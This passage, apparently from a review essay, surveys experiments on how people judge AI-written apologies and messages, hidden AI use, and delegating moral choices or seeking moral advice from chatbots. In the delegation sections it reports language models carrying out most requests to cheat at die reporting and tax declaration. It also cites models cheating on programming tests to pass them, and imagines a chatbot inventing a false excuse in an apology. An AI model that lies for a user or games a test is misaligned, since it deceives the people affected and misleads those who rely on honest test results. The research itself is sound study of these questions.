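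Grief could increase or reduce the penalty. Someone in the first week of grief may notice little beyond the sender's name and be glad to see it, while someone who feels abandoned may study every line for signs of who cares. People also keep condolence letters and reread them, whereas participants in experiments give their ratings within minutes. One student whom Liu and colleagues interviewed worried about taking a single sentence of a condolence to heart and later learning that the AI had written it.

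## What happens when the use of AI is hidden, suspected or found out

In most of these experiments, researchers told participants who or what had written the message. A friend who receives a long apology doesn't start with that information. She may assume the sender wrote it, begin to wonder whether an AI did, hear the truth from the sender or find out some other way. Most of the experiments therefore leave out the situation that worried the student, who imagined treasuring a sentence and later learning that an AI wrote it.

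How far the labelled experiments apply to real life therefore depends on how often recipients suspect AI when nobody has mentioned it. If they rarely suspect it, most AI-written apologies get the same credit as unaided ones.

### When nobody mentions AI

In late 2024, Zhu and Molnar recruited 647 American adults for a survey experiment that didn't mention AI beforehand. Each participant imagined getting an email from someone called Alex. It was either a thank-you from a close friend, feedback from a colleague, or an application for a job as a nanny or a data analyst. ChatGPT had drafted all four emails.

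After participants read the email, the researchers told one group that Alex had written every word, and another that Alex had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing. They told a third group that either could be true, and told the last group nothing. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, thoughtfulness and skill. The researchers combined these ratings into a single score, where zero is the average for all participants.

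| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex | Implied suspicion of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 | 0% by definition |
| Nothing | 0.43 | About 0% |
| It could be either | 0.13 | About 19% |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 | 100% by definition |

Participants liked Alex much less when they knew that a chatbot had written the email (*d* = 1.69). But those who knew nothing about its origin liked Alex as much as those who knew that Alex had written it.

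The last column comes from a simple model of how people judge a sender when they are unsure. If $p$ is the probability that a chatbot wrote the message, the impression under uncertainty, $I_U$, should be a weighted average of the impressions that people form when they know a human ($I_H$) or an AI ($I_{AI}$) wrote it:

$$I_U = (1-p)\,I_H + p\,I_{AI}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the suspicion implied by the ratings:

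$$p = \frac{I_U - I_H}{I_{AI} - I_H} = \frac{0.13 - 0.39}{-0.94 - 0.39} = \frac{-0.26}{-1.33} \approx 0.195$$

Zhu and Molnar report 19.4%, and the small difference comes from rounding. People who had just read that the message might come entirely from a chatbot judged Alex as if the chance of that were about one in five. For the thank-you email, the closest of the four to an apology, the figure was 18.4%. The same calculation for the group that knew nothing gives −3%, which means effectively no suspicion. Allowing for sampling error in the comparison with the human-written email, the figure is unlikely to be above about 6%.

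Zhu and Molnar call these impressions overly positive, because 45.7% of their participants said they had used a chatbot in the past two weeks to write or edit a message to someone. But that is the share of people who had done so at least once, not the share of messages. Participants had done it on an average of 2.25 days out of 14 (16%), and presumably sent other messages unaided on those days. Many had probably only edited their own text, whereas the uncertain group was considering a message that a chatbot might have written in full. A suspicion of one in five may therefore be reasonable, or even too high. A suspicion of zero is too low, however, and the group that got no information was in the most realistic situation.

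The model also assumes that people weigh the two possibilities by their probability. They may instead give Alex the benefit of the doubt, since falsely accusing a friend could do more damage than being fooled by one. Zhu and Molnar suggest this, and add that people may want to believe that those close to them write their own messages. Participants guessed that 42.4% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message, but that only 34.0% of their own friends, relatives and close colleagues had.

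### An apology for a cancelled dinner

None of the four emails was an apology. *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes a second experiment that Zhu and Molnar ran seven months later with 654 new participants. This time the messages included a dating profile, a social media post about an internship and texts apologising for a cancelled dinner. Again, people thought less of senders they knew had used AI, and suspected nothing when they had no information about AI use.

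In the second experiment, participants who knew that AI had written the message thought the sender had put in less time and mental effort, and that the text reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. Perceived mental effort and accuracy statistically accounted for the entire penalty. Participants who weren't told who wrote the message assumed as much mental effort as those who knew that a human had written it. This supports the critics' view that readers treat writing as evidence of work and feeling, even when nobody did the work.

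But as with John's messages, the offence was mild and participants had no chance to reply. A friend who phones to talk about the letter might soon notice that the woman doesn't remember what was in it.

Molnar reports in an article for The Conversation that people who used generative AI at least every other day were no more suspicious than others when they had no information about AI use, though they penalised a known AI user slightly less. Evidently people can regularly send AI-written messages without wondering whether they receive them. Both experiments were over by mid-2025, and public awareness may have changed since.

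### What makes readers suspicious

Research on suspected AI use predates ChatGPT. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), Jakesch and colleagues reported three experiments on trust in Airbnb hosts. Participants trusted hosts less if they believed that AI had written the hosts' profiles, but only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles. The paper calls this the replicant effect. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) cites further evidence of the effect in chats, online dating and email.

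The condition about mixed profiles matters because if every host uses AI, using it doesn't distinguish a careless host from a careful one. Something similar could happen with apologies if everyone used a chatbot, which would support the defenders' expectation that the penalty will shrink as the practice spreads. But readers might then stop penalising chatbot letters only because they no longer learn much from any letter. For now people receive a mixture, so the effect can still occur.

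Suspicion can also affect live conversations. Dolan (2023), in *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy between the effects of perceived vs. actual*, describes research on a chat tool that offered AI-generated "smart replies". People who used the tool wrote more positively and saw each other more positively, but they judged a partner more negatively if they suspected them of using the replies. Negative judgments could also cause some of the suspicion, since a person who already finds someone cold may be quicker to suspect them of using AI.

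*The sequential replicant effect in interpersonal sincerity* (Cao and Li, 2026) tested whether suspicion spreads from one message to the next. As Lee describes the two preregistered experiments, 546 people played an instructor on an education platform who received a student's apology, and 561 played a teacher who received a thank-you letter. The message carried a clear cue that AI was involved, an ambiguous cue or no cue. Messages with clearer cues seemed less sincere. The cues accounted for roughly 14% of the variation in sincerity ratings for the apology and 9% for the thank-you letter, medium to large effects by the usual conventions.

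Before the experiment, some participants watched a 90-second video about people using AI in everyday conversation. They too were more suspicious of the next message, even though it showed no sign of AI use, and this suspicion lowered their ratings of its sincerity. In the thank-you experiment, the suspicion also made them less willing to return the kindness.

This fits Zhu and Molnar's finding that merely mentioning the possibility of AI lowered people's impression of Alex (*d* = 0.51 compared with saying nothing). In both cases a reminder had an effect that familiarity with AI did not. The effect seems to depend on whether the reader thinks of AI while reading. A friend who has just watched a news report about chatbot love letters might doubt an apology she would have believed the day before. It is unclear how long the effect of a reminder lasts, because Cao and Li's participants judged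 the messages in a single sitting and had no relationship with the sender.

If suspicion does spread, AI-written apologies also harm people who write their own. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* notes that most people can't reliably tell AI text from human text, and that they often rely on misleading clues such as wordiness and grammatical errors. Readers could therefore suspect a remorseful person who writes long, careful letters and miss a chatbot user who asks for something short and casual. People may be especially likely to doubt apologies if, as Dunn reported, they doubt positive AI-written messages more than negative ones.

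Khadpe and colleagues foresee a race in which everyone has to express more and more warmth to make the impression that an unaided message used to make. They suggest that a stuttered apology may then repair a relationship better than an eloquent one. That advantage would last only until people began asking chatbots to write stuttered apologies too.

### Classrooms and courts

Readers in some settings already check for AI. Molnar told Dolan that this has become part of most instructors' work, and that some may now see AI in entirely human writing. He pointed to lawsuits by students whose colleges had failed or expelled them over suspected AI use. He and Zhu are now testing whether high stakes make people more vigilant, or whether people start to doubt messages only after a bad experience of their own.

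Judges also have good reason to ask whether an offender's apology is sincere, because expressing remorse may lead to a lighter sentence. The Irish Examiner's *'Go back to ChatGPT to get a better reference than that'* (2026) takes its headline from a remark Judge Andrew Cody made to a man at Portlaoise District Court that October.

The man's document was a reference rather than an apology. A reference has value because another person vouches for the offender. If a chatbot wrote it, the judge may wonder whether that person knows the offender at all. An apology is supposed to show the offender's own remorse, so there is more reason to mind if the offender didn't write it. A judge can also question an offender in person, which the reader of an ordinary letter often can't do. We can't learn much about friends from classrooms or courts, because friends have less to gain from catching each other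 using AI.

### Owning up or being found out

A recipient's reaction to learning about the AI may depend on who tells her. In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, the researchers disclosed the AI use, so Alex neither confessed nor got caught. A sender who confesses might get some credit for honesty, while one who is found out could be blamed for deceit as well as lack of effort.

People say they want senders to disclose that they used AI. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins, in *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), showed 547 people a work email or social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote working. They told participants that JT had written it alone, had used AI to refine his thoughts, or had left it entirely to an AI tool. Participants then rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

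| Who wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

The same people rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7 when asked about AI writing in general. Sahebi and colleagues use the term "disclosure paradox" for people wanting senders to disclose AI use but thinking less of them when they do. Participants didn't expect to react that way. On average, they rated how they would view a text whose author disclosed AI help at 4.17, where 4 was neutral and higher was more positive.

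Their prediction was better than it seems, because the question was about AI that *helps* someone write, and such help made no significant difference to trust for the work email. The large drop came when AI did all the writing. The paradox is therefore clearest for full delegation, although AI help did reduce trust for the social media post. An opinion about remote working is also very different from an apology. Claessens and colleagues found that even openly using AI for ideas and feedback on an apology made a person seem less warm.

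Sahebi and colleagues had no group that read the text without being told who wrote it, so they didn't measure how much JT would have gained by saying nothing about its authorship. Zhu and Molnar's results suggest that people would have assumed he wrote it himself.

Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, legal analysts, recruiters and investors, according to Lee. People trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, but trust fell most when somebody else revealed it. According to Sahebi and colleagues, Schilke and Reimann think disclosure raises doubts about legitimacy, because others can't tell which parts of the task the person did or who is responsible for the result. When somebody else reveals the AI use, people presumably have the same doubts and also wonder why the person kept quiet.

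These were work tasks, and the ranking may differ among friends. Exposure could well be worse for the woman with the birthday letter, because she was apologising for a lie and her friend would find a second deception in the apology.

But people may not condemn secrecy as strongly as the paradox suggests. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) describes two studies by Purcell and colleagues of tools that alter text, voice or video. When 477 British adults rated open and secret use side by side, open use scored 3.41 out of 5 for acceptability and secret use 2.72. But when 765 American adults each rated only one kind, the scores were 56.87 and 53.62 out of 100, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. People may object to secrecy mainly when prompted to compare it with openness, for example by a question about how important disclosure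 is. The data come from 2021 and 2022, though, before ChatGPT was widely used.

### The incentive to hide it

These results give a sender who cares only about making a good impression a strong reason to say nothing. Zhu and Molnar's averages show roughly how strong. Suppose a chatbot wrote the whole message. Alex scores −0.94 if the recipient knows this, and 0.43 if nobody mentions AI. Let $q$ be the chance that the recipient later finds out, and $E$ the impression she then has, which should be lower than −0.94 if exposure is worse than confession. Hiding the AI gives the better average impression if

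$$(1-q)(0.43) + qE > -0.94, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q < \frac{1.37}{0.43 - E}$$

If discovery lowered the recipient's impression to −2, an invented figure, hiding the use of AI would leave a better impression on average than disclosing it, as long as the chance of discovery was below 56%. If discovery lowered the impression to −5, far worse than anything in the experiment, the threshold would be 25%. In Zhu and Molnar's experiments, recipients who were given no information didn't suspect AI use, so the chance of discovery from a single message is probably well below either threshold.

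The chance of discovery may be higher in a long friendship. The friend might ask directly, see the chat on a shared laptop or receive a very similar letter from someone else. A 5% chance of discovery each year adds up to 64% over 20 years. But a friend who learns the truth after 15 good years may only laugh.

The calculation also leaves out the option of writing the letter without help. The experiments used the same polished text for the "human" message, so they don't show how Alex would have fared with a clumsier one. Unaided writing would have to make a very bad impression to score below −0.94. For someone willing to be honest about how they wrote an apology, the experiments favour writing it themselves over having a chatbot write it and saying so.

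The incentive to hide AI use also affects people other than the sender and recipient. Molnar told Dolan that heavy AI users can come across as more articulate than people who can't or won't use it, "unless they admit that they used AI. And why would they?" The penalty then falls mostly on people who are honest about using it. A recipient who knows only about the friends who admit it will also underestimate how many use a chatbot, which makes her less suspicious of the rest.

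If enough people find out about AI use in personal messages, readers may stop treating written messages as evidence of care. Molnar notes in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that some employers already discount cover letters and rely more on personal recommendations. He advises anyone who wants a message to seem heartfelt to phone, leave a voicemail or say it in person.

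### The sender's conscience

Senders may feel bad about using AI without saying so. One of the 14 participants in Fu and colleagues' study called AI help cheating, but the study is too small to show how common that reaction is. The regrets in the Claude conversations are weaker evidence of guilt, because people may have regretted the message's consequences rather than letting someone think they wrote it.

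A sender might feel guilty for at least two reasons. One is taking credit for words that aren't theirs. Disclosing the help should remove most of that guilt, but it should be just as strong if a friend secretly wrote the letter instead of a chatbot. The other is having given the recipient too little time and thought. Disclosure wouldn't remove that guilt, but spending an hour revising the chatbot's draft should reduce it. An experiment could separate the two by varying disclosure and effort independently and asking senders how guilty they felt.

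Purcell and colleagues found that participants rated AI use as slightly more acceptable for others than for themselves. The double standard in Setionago's title is mainly about how likely people think they and others are to use AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the American participants put the likelihood that others would use the tools at 71.41 and their own at 40.44.

Some participants may have understated their own likely use because they thought it looked bad. Many may also have taken the vague word "others" to mean strangers. Zhu and Molnar's participants likewise thought that people close to them used chatbots for messages less than Americans in general did. Someone can therefore believe that many people send AI-written messages without suspecting that a close friend's message is one of them.

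Lee's rule of thumb for senders is that help they feel they have to hide is already too much help. The rule gives a sensible answer for the woman with the birthday letter, since she would least like her friend to see the two-line prompt. But people also hide help because they are ashamed of needing it. A man who has a chatbot correct his spelling may keep quiet about it because he is embarrassed about his schooling, even though every thought in the letter is his.

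## How people behave when a machine carries out a moral choice for them

People hide AI help for worse reasons than shame about their spelling. Suppose the woman with the birthday letter types "write an apology that will make her forgive me", and the chatbot falsely adds that she went to the other party only because a colleague was in trouble. She didn't ask for that lie and would never have typed it herself, but now she can tell it just by leaving it in.

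People who delegate a moral choice to a machine might have it do what they would have done anyway, or delegating might change what they are willing to have done. The main experiments on this question use small sums of money rather than apologies, because researchers can then count exactly how much someone lied about or kept.

### Reporting dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, many of them using the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants saw a die roll on a screen and reported the number, earning one US cent for a 1, two cents for a 2 and so on. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which paid 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if all reported as sixes.

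In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways.

| Who reports | What the participant does | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Reports each roll | 95% |
| Program, explicit rules | States which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
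| Program, example data | Picks one of three sets of sample reports to train it | About 50% |
| Program, general goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to what makes cheating morally uncomfortable, including having to see oneself as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to get there, without spelling out the lie as they would by writing "if the die shows 1, report 6". The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview with the researchers, compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it, instead of telling them how to lie on the form.

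But vagueness can't explain the whole pattern, because honesty fell by 20 points even when participants had to write explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. The 15% figure also partly reflects the design of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so people turning it at random would have been "honest" about 14% of the time. Some participants may have seen the middle of the dial as a fair compromise. The main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories, so the effect is real, but "85% cheated" overstates it.

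In a second study, 596 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of the method offered, although the researchers had predicted that more would delegate when the instructions could be vague, as they might if they wanted an excuse to cheat. Those who delegated were about as honest as in the first study. Allowing vague instructions seems to do more to change what people ask for once they delegate than to attract people who want to cheat.

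### Requests in plain words

In the next study, 390 participants instructed a human agent and a chatbot in written sentences, which is closer to how people ordinarily use chatbots. Based on what the writers said they had wanted, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the level for explicit rules and far below the level for the dial. Outside raters thought 40% of the instructions were dishonest, so some writers may have been hinting at more than they admitted. There was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human agent.

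Human agents refused to cheat much more often than language models did. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer of the instructions wanted. Many still refused to cheat. Across this experiment and a later one about tax, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. When models received such requests in the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98% of them and Meta's Llama 3.3 carried out 79%. Models also obeyed instructions written for people, and many people refused instructions written for models, so the wording didn't cause the difference.

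In the tax experiment, 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross, so under-reporting reduced the donation. On average, participants intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The models complied with about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, a lower rate than in the die-roll task but a higher rate than that of human agents.

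Cheating can therefore increase even if nobody's intentions get worse. In the die-roll task, about 14% of the instructions to the chatbot asked for full cheating, or 140 in every 1,000. Human agents who obeyed 40% of the time would carry out 56 of those 140, while a model that obeyed 98% of the time would carry out 137. Likewise, if the woman had asked a friend to invent an excuse, the friend might have told her not to be silly.

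### A choice with nothing to gain

People also delegate moral choices that can't make them any money. In two experiments, Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked 5,639 people to choose between two donations. By default, $5 would go to a charity to buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could instead send $7 to a charity to give vitamin A to seven children. Both prevent deaths among young children, and the choice did not affect participants' pay. Where the decision was real, the researchers carried it out for one participant in ten.

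Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to another participant and others to an AI they were told nothing more about. Those who delegated would never find out which donation was made.

| Experiment | Delegated when offered a person | Delegated when offered an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First: 800 people, mostly students in Germany | 6.75% | 17% |
| Second: about 4,800 adults in Germany and the US | 18.3% | 27.8% |
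| Second, real donation only | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second, imagined donation only | 20.7% | 25.9% |

Real consequences made people less willing to pass the choice to a stranger but more willing to pass it to an AI. People also delegated more when they found the choice hard. In the second experiment, 41.0% of those who called the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who called it very easy. This suggests that they weren't delegating out of indifference.

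Hüholt and Szech think people adjusted their beliefs about the AI to justify handing over the decision. Participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions from 1 to 5. Those who could delegate to an AI gave it 2.81 on average when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was imagined. Those who could delegate only to a person gave AI 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI.

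This effect is small (*d* = 0.17) and has a more innocent explanation. People who learn that researchers will let an AI direct real charity money could reasonably infer that it must be fairly good at the job. The AI was actually a neural network the researchers had trained to imitate participants who made the choice themselves, so there was little reason to expect it to do better than they would.

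The students' explanations can also be read either way. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 30 said it would make a better decision and 13 said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, only 1 expected a better decision, while 12 wanted to hand over responsibility. About the same number in each group admitted to avoiding responsibility, and the AI's greater popularity went along with claims that it would decide better. Students would give these answers if they were making excuses, but also if they sincerely trusted the AI.

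### Ten dollars to divide

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman (2025) used a dictator game, in which participants split $10 with a recipient who had to accept the result. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the decision. If they did, ChatGPT carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% of participants involved ChatGPT, even though this made the experiment much longer.

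Participants who involved ChatGPT gave the recipient significantly less than those who didn't. This comparison alone can't prove that delegation reduced giving, because people who choose to use an AI may differ from those who don't. But the most obvious difference wouldn't explain the result, since participants with more generous dispositions were more likely to involve ChatGPT and would be expected to give more without delegation. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that such people feel worse about keeping the money and so gain more from shifting some of the blame.

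A control condition tested whether ChatGPT's apparent agency mattered by replacing it with an ordinary computer program that followed the same steps. Any machine puts distance between giver and recipient, and the comparison separated that effect from ChatGPT's role as a possible bearer of responsibility. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. This fits the explanation that people use ChatGPT to shift responsibility, though some may have come to see it as responsible only after deciding to use it.

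### Room for an excuse

These experiments all involve what economists call moral wiggle room, which is any feature of a situation that makes it hard to attribute someone's action to a selfish motive. It lets people act selfishly, or avoid a hard choice, while still thinking well of themselves.

In the die-roll task, the vague instruction gives participants an excuse, since "maximize profit" doesn't literally mean "lie". In the donation experiments, the excuse comes from uncertainty about the AI's ability. Passing a moral choice to an AI can look like consulting an expert, and the less people know about the AI, the harder that claim is to disprove. It is hard to defend leaving the choice to a random stranger, because there is no reason to think the stranger will choose better. In the dictator game, participants can tell themselves that ChatGPT had a part in the result.

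People who use an ordinary chatbot can make all three excuses. The woman's request mentions forgiveness but not honesty. She can tell herself that the model understands apologies better than she does. If her friend asks about the colleague in trouble, she can say that the chatbot added that. Still, the plain-language results suggest that most people wouldn't use these excuses to be dishonest. About three-quarters of the instructions in the die-roll task asked for honest reports, even though participants could easily have written a vaguer request.

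### Who feels responsible, and who gets the blame

Responsibility shifting means delegating a choice in order to feel or appear less responsible for it. The evidence that people feel less responsible is weaker than the evidence that they behave differently. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and other moral emotions, and found no clear pattern.

Hüholt and Szech found that people who delegated a decision felt less responsible than those who kept it, but it made little difference whether they delegated to a person or an AI. They combined ratings of how responsible people wanted to be, how responsible they felt and how much moral obligation they felt. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who kept the decision averaged about 4.0 when the alternative was a person and 4.1 when it was an AI, while those who delegated averaged 3.2 and 3.1. Hüholt and Szech call the reduction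 "stronger" for AI, but most of the extra reduction comes from the slightly higher ratings of people who had turned the AI down. The data cannot establish whether delegating made people feel less responsible or whether those who already felt less responsible delegated.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people make a dictator-game decision jointly with either another person or a machine. The type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty people felt, and only a small, insignificant effect on what they chose. A machine may be no better than a person for sharing the blame. But the experiment predates chatbots that can seem to understand a moral problem, and its participants shared the decision rather than delegating it.

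Other people may not accept a machine's involvement as an excuse. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants judged cases in which a team caused a morally bad outcome, and they held a human member more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human. Earlier results, including Hohenstein and Jung's on AI-assisted messages, suggest the opposite. Hüholt and Szech cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which people punished a decision-maker less for a bad result when that person had delegated the decision to a machine.

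People also seem to assign more responsibility to AI for their own wrongs than for other people's, according to work by Dong and Bocian (2024) that Hüholt and Szech cite. The woman may sincerely believe that the chatbot is partly to blame for the false excuse, while her friend may see blaming the chatbot as another excuse.

Even a person whose job is to supervise an AI may divide the responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw drones in a simulation, a task close to that of Vallor's officer. Those who had a choice spread responsibility over themselves, the AI and its developer. Restricting their choices could make the outcome safer, but it risked weakening their moral responsibility.

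### When delegation makes people kinder

Some experiments find that people act less selfishly when they delegate. Terrucha and Köbis are running a large preregistered study of four games, and RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) describes the first results. In the dictator game, people made more generous choices when they delegated to an AI than when they played themselves, the opposite of what Tontrup and Sprigman's result would suggest. In the other three games, where the outcome depends on what both players do, delegation reduced cooperation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a benefit in a different game.

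The two dictator-game results don't necessarily conflict. Tontrup and Sprigman's participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT as an intermediary with the recipient. Terrucha and Köbis required some participants to delegate, and had people set rules, goals, training data or prompts for their agents. Deciding on a rule in advance could make some people think about what is fair, while deciding on the spot leaves them focused on the money. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the effect of delegation depends heavily on how people delegate.

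Selfish delegation predates AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people could choose human agents to give away money for them, and tended to choose those who gave the least.

### Disliking moral machines and using them anyway

These findings seem to conflict with a well-known result from 2018. Bigman and Gray found that people dislike machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turn out well. According to Hüholt and Szech's summary, people objected because they thought machines lack the full ability to think and feel that such decisions require.

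Both findings can hold because they concern different situations. Bigman and Gray's participants judged as outsiders whether a machine should decide, whereas people in the donation experiments faced an unpleasant choice themselves and could avoid making it. Someone can disapprove of machines making moral decisions in general and still be tempted to let one decide when facing such a choice. Freisinger and Schneider (2024) found a similar split over hypothetical layoffs. People deciding on their own behalf were relatively keen to delegate to AI, while those whom the decision would affect preferred a human.

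A patient who rejects a medical AI would usually have a doctor instead, but Hüholt and Szech's participants could turn only to an unknown fellow participant. Someone could prefer an AI to a random stranger and still think that neither should decide.

Most people chose to make the decision themselves. Even in the second experiment, 72% of those who could delegate to an AI chose not to, and average ratings of AI's ability stayed below the midpoint of the scale. In Köbis's plain-language experiments, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated. An assistant that made it easy for people to keep the choice would suit that majority, but it might do less for the minority who want to avoid making it.

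### From cents to friendships

Participants in the die-roll task could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. People who would never deceive a friend may cheat for such a small sum, or people may cheat more when they stand to gain more. The task has some value as a guide to everyday behavior, since earlier research links cheating on it to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. But the money comes only from a research budget. The tax experiment took money from a charity that participants supported, and the donation experiments affected real children, yet no participant had to face the person who lost out. The woman would see her friend again, which gives her both a stronger reason to be honest and a stronger reason to want an excuse.

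Figures on how often models obey go out of date quickly. Köbis and colleagues tested the four models in January 2025, and *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how much behavior can change with a new version. It gave 44 model versions programming tasks in which they could cheat to pass a test. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cheated in all 60 attempts and Claude Sonnet 5, released in June, cheated in 80%, but Claude Opus 5, released in July, cheated in only 1.7%. These rates don't show how often the same models would obey a user who asked them to cheat, since no user had asked, but they do make 98% a poor estimate for any particular model today.

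Newer models don't make the findings about people out of date in the same way, because the dial and the explicit rules controlled simple programs, and participants in the donation experiments never saw the AI at work. But how people think of these systems could change. As people learn more about what a chatbot does well and badly, they may find it harder to pretend it is an expert on their friendships, or they may come to trust it more.

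Each of these experiments also took a single session, which is too short to show whether delegation becomes a habit. The first results from Terrucha and Köbis suggest how it might, since people were more likely to delegate again when delegating had earned them more than playing the game themselves. Being forgiven because of a false excuse is a reward in much the same way.

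## How far people follow a model's moral advice

Many people who ask a chatbot a moral question mean to make the decision themselves. If Ruth asks whether to tell Anna about Paul and follows the chatbot's advice to speak up, she may have found its reasons convincing, or she may have deferred to it.

Anna hears the news in both cases, so Ruth's behaviour alone doesn't show whether she deferred to the adviser or responded to its reasons. Experiments can try to separate the two by changing the adviser or the reasons. People who defer should follow an adviser more readily if they respect it, while people who respond to reasons should be harder to move with a verdict alone.

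### Pushing a stranger off a bridge

The first well-known experiment with ChatGPT used the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023, *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*) asked it several times whether the sacrifice was right. Some of its answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. They recruited 1,851 Americans and showed each one of these answers, attributed either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

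Some participants judged whether to push a large stranger off a bridge to stop the trolley, which most people normally think is wrong. Among those who read advice from ChatGPT in favor of pushing, 63% thought it was right, compared with 25% of those who read advice against it. The figures for the moral adviser were 72% and 17%. Advice also shifted judgments about a milder version, in which someone diverts the trolley with a switch.

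Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they said they would have made varied with the advice they had read, which suggests that not all of them were right. Only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same way unaided.

The analysis covers only the 767 people who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. Krügel and colleagues planned this exclusion in advance, but it may exaggerate the effect. Someone who rejected the advice might misremember it as matching their own view, and the analysis would then exclude a person the advice hadn't swayed.

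*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) is a follow-up by the same researchers, with 1,269 participants. Half of the answers had the argument removed and gave only the recommendation. The table shows the share of participants who thought it right to push the stranger.

| Advice | Told to push | Told not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
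| ChatGPT, recommendation only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser, recommendation only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Participants found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. Those who followed ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than others gave the moral adviser, yet they rated the same advice as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6, when the advice included an argument). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people accepted the advice first and justified it afterwards, crediting the argument because they couldn't credit a chatbot with moral authority. On this account, people follow advice because a dilemma is unpleasant and any advice offers an easy way out. *Justification optional*, the published version, says more cautiously that advice "might" offer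 this.

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to save others, so a few sentences of argument may add little. Few people will ever face that choice, and reasons could matter more in a problem they might have themselves.

### A laptop promised to an uncle

Landes and colleagues used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, someone agrees to sell their uncle a laptop for $200 and then learns that it would sell for $300 online.

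In one study, 189 people in Britain read six dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that favoured either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed the author was Frederick Shields, who held a PhD in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the model (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), but they were no more persuaded by the advice when they believed it was his.

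The second study tested whether a chatbot's bad record would deter people from following its advice. Its 490 participants first judged the laptop dilemma or one about a used car, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the quality of the useless version at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, and the helpful version at 38.

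AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, and participants judged it again. AdviceAI's record made no significant difference. Landes and colleagues' model estimates imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whichever version they had used, while generous advice moved them only 6 to 11 points the other way. The paper's overall figure, an average change of 18.5 points, is less informative because it counts movement away from the advice as well as towards it.

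So people didn't seem to be deferring to advisers they respected, but they might have been weighing the reasons or deferring to any answer that looked reasonable. In the third study, 663 people received selfish advice from the helpful AdviceAI. One group read the original reasons, such as what an extra $100 could pay for. Another read a recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the sale.

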